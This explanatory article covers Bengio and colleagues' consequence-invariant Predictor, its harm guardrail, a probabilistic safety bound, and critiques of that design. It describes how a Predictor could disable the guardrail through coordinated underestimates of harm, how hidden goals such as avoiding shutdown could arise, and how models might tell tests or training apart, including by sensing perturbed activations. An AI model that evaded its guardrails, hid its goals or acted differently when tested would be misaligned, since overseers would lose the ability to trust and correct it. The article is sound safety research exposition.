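P_0 is the prior, D_n is a fixed dataset of n records, and P_n(y | x) is the probability of statement y given x. Training adjusts the Predictor Q to reduce a loss J(Q), which is zero only when Q agrees with P_n on every query. Bengio and colleagues call P_n honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, though it can still be wrong.

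### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no update depends on what the model's deployed outputs cause in the world. This excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results and choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how well they did after deployment. The Predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

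Some predictions make themselves true. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing keeps its customers calm, so the chance stays at 5%, while a forecast of 90% causes a run on the bank and raises the chance to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system rewarded for accuracy after the event could choose which future to bring about. The Predictor is instead trained to estimate how likely failure would be if it answered 5%, and how likely if it answered 90%. Separate code then uses an explicit rule to choose which forecast to release, such as preferring the less harmful one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such counterfactual questions is an open problem.

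The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let σ be any reversible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the Predictor that answers each query as Q answers the rearranged one. Then:

- A Predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every σ and every query.
- A loss is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every σ.
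- A training process ν is consequence-invariant if ν(σQ_t | σQ_t−1) = ν(Q_t | Q_t−1) for every σ, so that it is equally likely to make an update and the rearranged version of that update.

The posterior P_n meets the first condition, because σ changes neither the prior nor the data. An untrained network almost certainly doesn't, because its errors are asymmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose only the second and third conditions, on the loss and the training process.

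One of their examples shows what the first condition would exclude. A marker moves left or right along a number line, and the probability that it moves right equals the deployed prediction, which must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant Predictor's probabilities of "right" at +1 and −1 must add up to 1. A Predictor that steered the marker towards +3 would predict 0.75 at both positions, for a total of 1.5, and so would violate the condition. But one that steered towards 0 would predict 0.25 at +1 and 0.75 at −1, which satisfies it. Invariance therefore permits goals that the rearrangements leave unchanged. It also doesn't constrain predictions about anything the past already determines.

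### The guardrail and the dangerous Predictor

Designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system copying its own weights to an outside server. Before the system releases an answer q in context c, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the log odds of H:

> Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q))

The logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)). If Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers choose, the guardrail withholds the answer. Suppose α is 0.5 and the Predictor estimates the probability of H at 0.1% if the answer is withheld and 0.3% if it is released. Then Δ is 1.10, so the guardrail withholds the answer. If the Predictor wrongly estimates the second probability at 0.12%, Δ is 0.18 and the guardrail releases the answer. The same check can apply to actions. In an example from Lu and Bengio, before an agent may install a software patch, the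 Predictor estimates whether the patch would interrupt an essential service.

Because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a Predictor that underestimates harm can disable it. The definition of a dangerous Predictor measures what happens then:

> a_H(Q) = max(0, logit P_n(H | deploy Q with its guardrail) − logit P_n(H | withhold every answer))

Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe, the total increase in risk that the designers will accept. This definition doesn't refer to goals, so it applies equally to a Predictor that schemes and one that has an unlucky pattern of errors.

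### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into loss bands, each containing those with nearly the same loss. Their Theorem 5.26 then states:

> ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- ν_t(dangerous) is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after t steps of training.
- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at initialisation, when the network's settings are still random.
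- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The proof is a weighted average, which the following made-up numbers illustrate. C_bad is 1,000.

| Loss band | Share of trained Predictors | Dangerous at initialisation | Dangerous after training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | 80% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion |
| Lower loss | 20% | 5 in a trillion | 5 in a billion |

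At most 1.8 trained Predictors in a billion are dangerous. The theorem gives a weaker limit of 5 in a billion because it uses the worst band for every Predictor.

The theorem assumes only that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. The proof does not use consequence invariance, but consequence invariance is a reason to expect C_bad to be small, and the limit is useful only if it is. If C_bad were a trillion in this example, the limit would be above 1 and would exclude nothing.

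The wider safety case also assumes that the prior and data are neutral, that the loss gives enough weight to questions about harm, and that even the honest posterior P_n would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish the last assumption. If 100 answers each raised the log odds of H by an acceptable 0.05, and the effects added up, the odds would rise about 148-fold.

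### Coordinated errors in place of a goal

The argument uses a pattern of errors in place of the notion of a goal. To cause a harm that takes many steps, a Predictor must underestimate the risk at each step. Bengio and colleagues expect that few random Predictors have such a pattern and that training does not reward it. Bengio similarly argued in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

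They give the example of a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in total. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

Errors in neural networks are often strongly correlated, because one internal feature can affect many outputs. Suppose a single blind spot, such as treating flattery as harmless, makes a Predictor approve all 10,000 messages. If one random Predictor in a million has this blind spot, R_shell is at least about one in a million.

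An appendix to the paper estimates the rarity geometrically. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the probability that at least a share v of the squared error falls on those m dimensions is at most

> exp(−(d/2) · D(v ‖ m/d)), where D(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With made-up values of d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 0.05, the typical share is 1% and the limit is about 10^−90. But Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. If the typical share were 4%, the same formula would give a limit of about 1 in 400.

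### Does rarity at initialisation survive training?

The rarity of dangerous Predictors at initialisation does not show that training will avoid them, because accurate Predictors are also extremely rare at initialisation and training is meant to find those. The argument therefore depends on dangerous Predictors being rare among equally accurate ones, and on training not favouring them within that group. Bengio and colleagues reply that training has no direct signal pointing to the dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only through accidental correlations with quantities it does respond to, such as gradients. They suggest testing whether those quantities predict danger.

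The symmetry condition gives limited help in ruling out hidden goals. It requires training to treat mirror-image outcomes alike, but training could meet it and still favour Predictors that steer towards something. Suppose a tenth of trained Predictors steer, each towards one of 1,000 equally likely outcomes. Only one in 10,000 steers towards any particular outcome, but if avoiding shutdown helps to reach all 1,000, up to a tenth of the Predictors might try to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues cite arguments that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. To exclude this case, they need their further claim that training for accuracy doesn't favour steering at all.

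Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. The team propose training many Predictors and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it.

### Could accurate prediction produce a goal?

Bengio and colleagues argue that training a system to reduce its prediction error won't teach it to make the world more predictable, because the dataset is fixed during training and influencing the world can't reduce the loss. Later observations may be used to train a new Predictor, but they don't reduce the current one's loss. This argument covers a single training run. A developer who kept retraining until a deployed Predictor produced welcome results would again be selecting for consequences.

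A goal might also arise inside the calculation. Predicting well requires choosing what to compute, and a network might learn to make these choices by pursuing a goal of its own. The Predictor also has to model scheming people to forecast what they do, so it may already have much of the machinery for scheming. This is a case of the more general worry about mesa-optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

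The reply is that such an optimiser would either reveal itself or have to make coordinated errors. The design includes an Explainer, which proposes statements relevant to a query, such as "the company is hiding a fault". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and uses the statements in its answer, so people can inspect the reasoning. An optimiser that kept its plans out of these statements would have to distort many estimates of harm, which would increase the loss.

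But the increase in loss may be tiny, because the loss is an average, like MEG, and a distortion that depends on a rare trigger barely changes it. The defence then depends on Predictors with such distortions being rare among those with similar loss. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

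### The missing conversion step

The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no algorithm. The method must decide which records are facts, and the posterior treats every fact as certain. If it classified the company's statement as a measurement, the probability that the product is safe would be 100% instead of 52%.

Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checking the data and withholding answers when in doubt. Systematic errors would be worse, because if the conversion regularly treated reassuring claims as facts, the posterior itself would underestimate harm. The definition of a dangerous Predictor uses that posterior to measure harm, so a Predictor that copied the mistake perfectly could count as safe.

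Even with correct labels, the Predictor could learn to treat "X is true" as "experts say X", the same confusion Friedman and Duede describe for probes. The paper's answer is that a real fact explains measurements, translations and conflicting claims more compactly than a pattern of opinion does. It presents this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing the Predictor's answers about what is true with its answers about what people say.

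### Outside criticism and exclusions

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the earlier proposal, objects that nobody can learn the correct causes of things from passive data without causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually precede their effects. The 2026 design assumes this order, and its data can include the results of other people's experiments. The critique also notes that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. A guardrail could withhold that answer only if the designers' definition of H covered the resulting harm.

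Other critics doubt that people would use the system safely. In comments on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), one reader compared a weapon that answers questions about where to aim with one that simply shoots, and expected the second to win. Another predicted that many people would ask a Scientist AI how to build superintelligence without asking whether that was safe. These objections limit how much safety the bound would bring, without invalidating the bound itself.

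LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also does not cover agents built around the Predictor, although LawZero plans to build them. Such an agent could ask the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely, then take the action with the highest probability. This agent would have a goal, so its safety would need a separate argument. The bound also applies only to a single Predictor, not to several that interact.

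No one has yet tested the Predictor itself experimentally. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. According to 80000_Hours, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It also plans to fine-tune existing models, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees.

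### Hiding a variable instead of its consequences

A second substitute for a definition of goals is to show that a network's outputs never depend on certain information. Let z be information about a forbidden variable, such as whether a camera is on, and let x be everything else the network observes. The requirement is

> π(a | x, z) = π(a | x, z′) for every action a, every x, and all values z and z′

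Unlike consequence invariance, which restricts how training selects a network, this requirement restricts what the finished network does. Developers can meet the requirement by removing z from the input. They could also try to prove that a network that receives z meets it, but this would require verifying the finished network.

The requirement excludes some kinds of hidden objective. For example, if z is whether the instructions mention a test, a network that behaves well only when they do would fail the requirement. But a network can pursue a goal about a variable without having information about that variable, as three rules for a mouse beside the camera's "off" button show.

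| Rule | Depends on whether the camera is on? | Camera afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Press "off" only if the camera is on | yes | off |
| Always press "off" | no | off |
| Never press | no | unchanged |

The second rule passes, although it turns the camera off as reliably as the first. A network that is invariant to forbidden information can therefore still have any goal that it can achieve without feedback about the forbidden variable. Removing every path by which the network can affect the camera would be more effective, because the network's MEG for the camera would then be exactly 0. Graphical incentive analysis looks for paths of this kind.

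The network may also infer the forbidden variable z from something else, as Santos-Grueiro's lava-crossing agent recognised tests by their guardrails. Preventing this requires that nothing in x reveal z, which is hard to ensure when z is whether a test is under way.

Some clues about whether a model is in training don't appear in its input. LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment in which researchers disturbed the activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, during a chosen sentence. They either masked some activations, as a common training technique called dropout does, or added random noise, which developers sometimes do when a model is in use. The models could easily tell which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Given labelled examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Qwen3-32B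 could do so to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger. A model might therefore be able to tell whether it is in training even if the text is identical, and a proof that varied only the text would not cover that clue.
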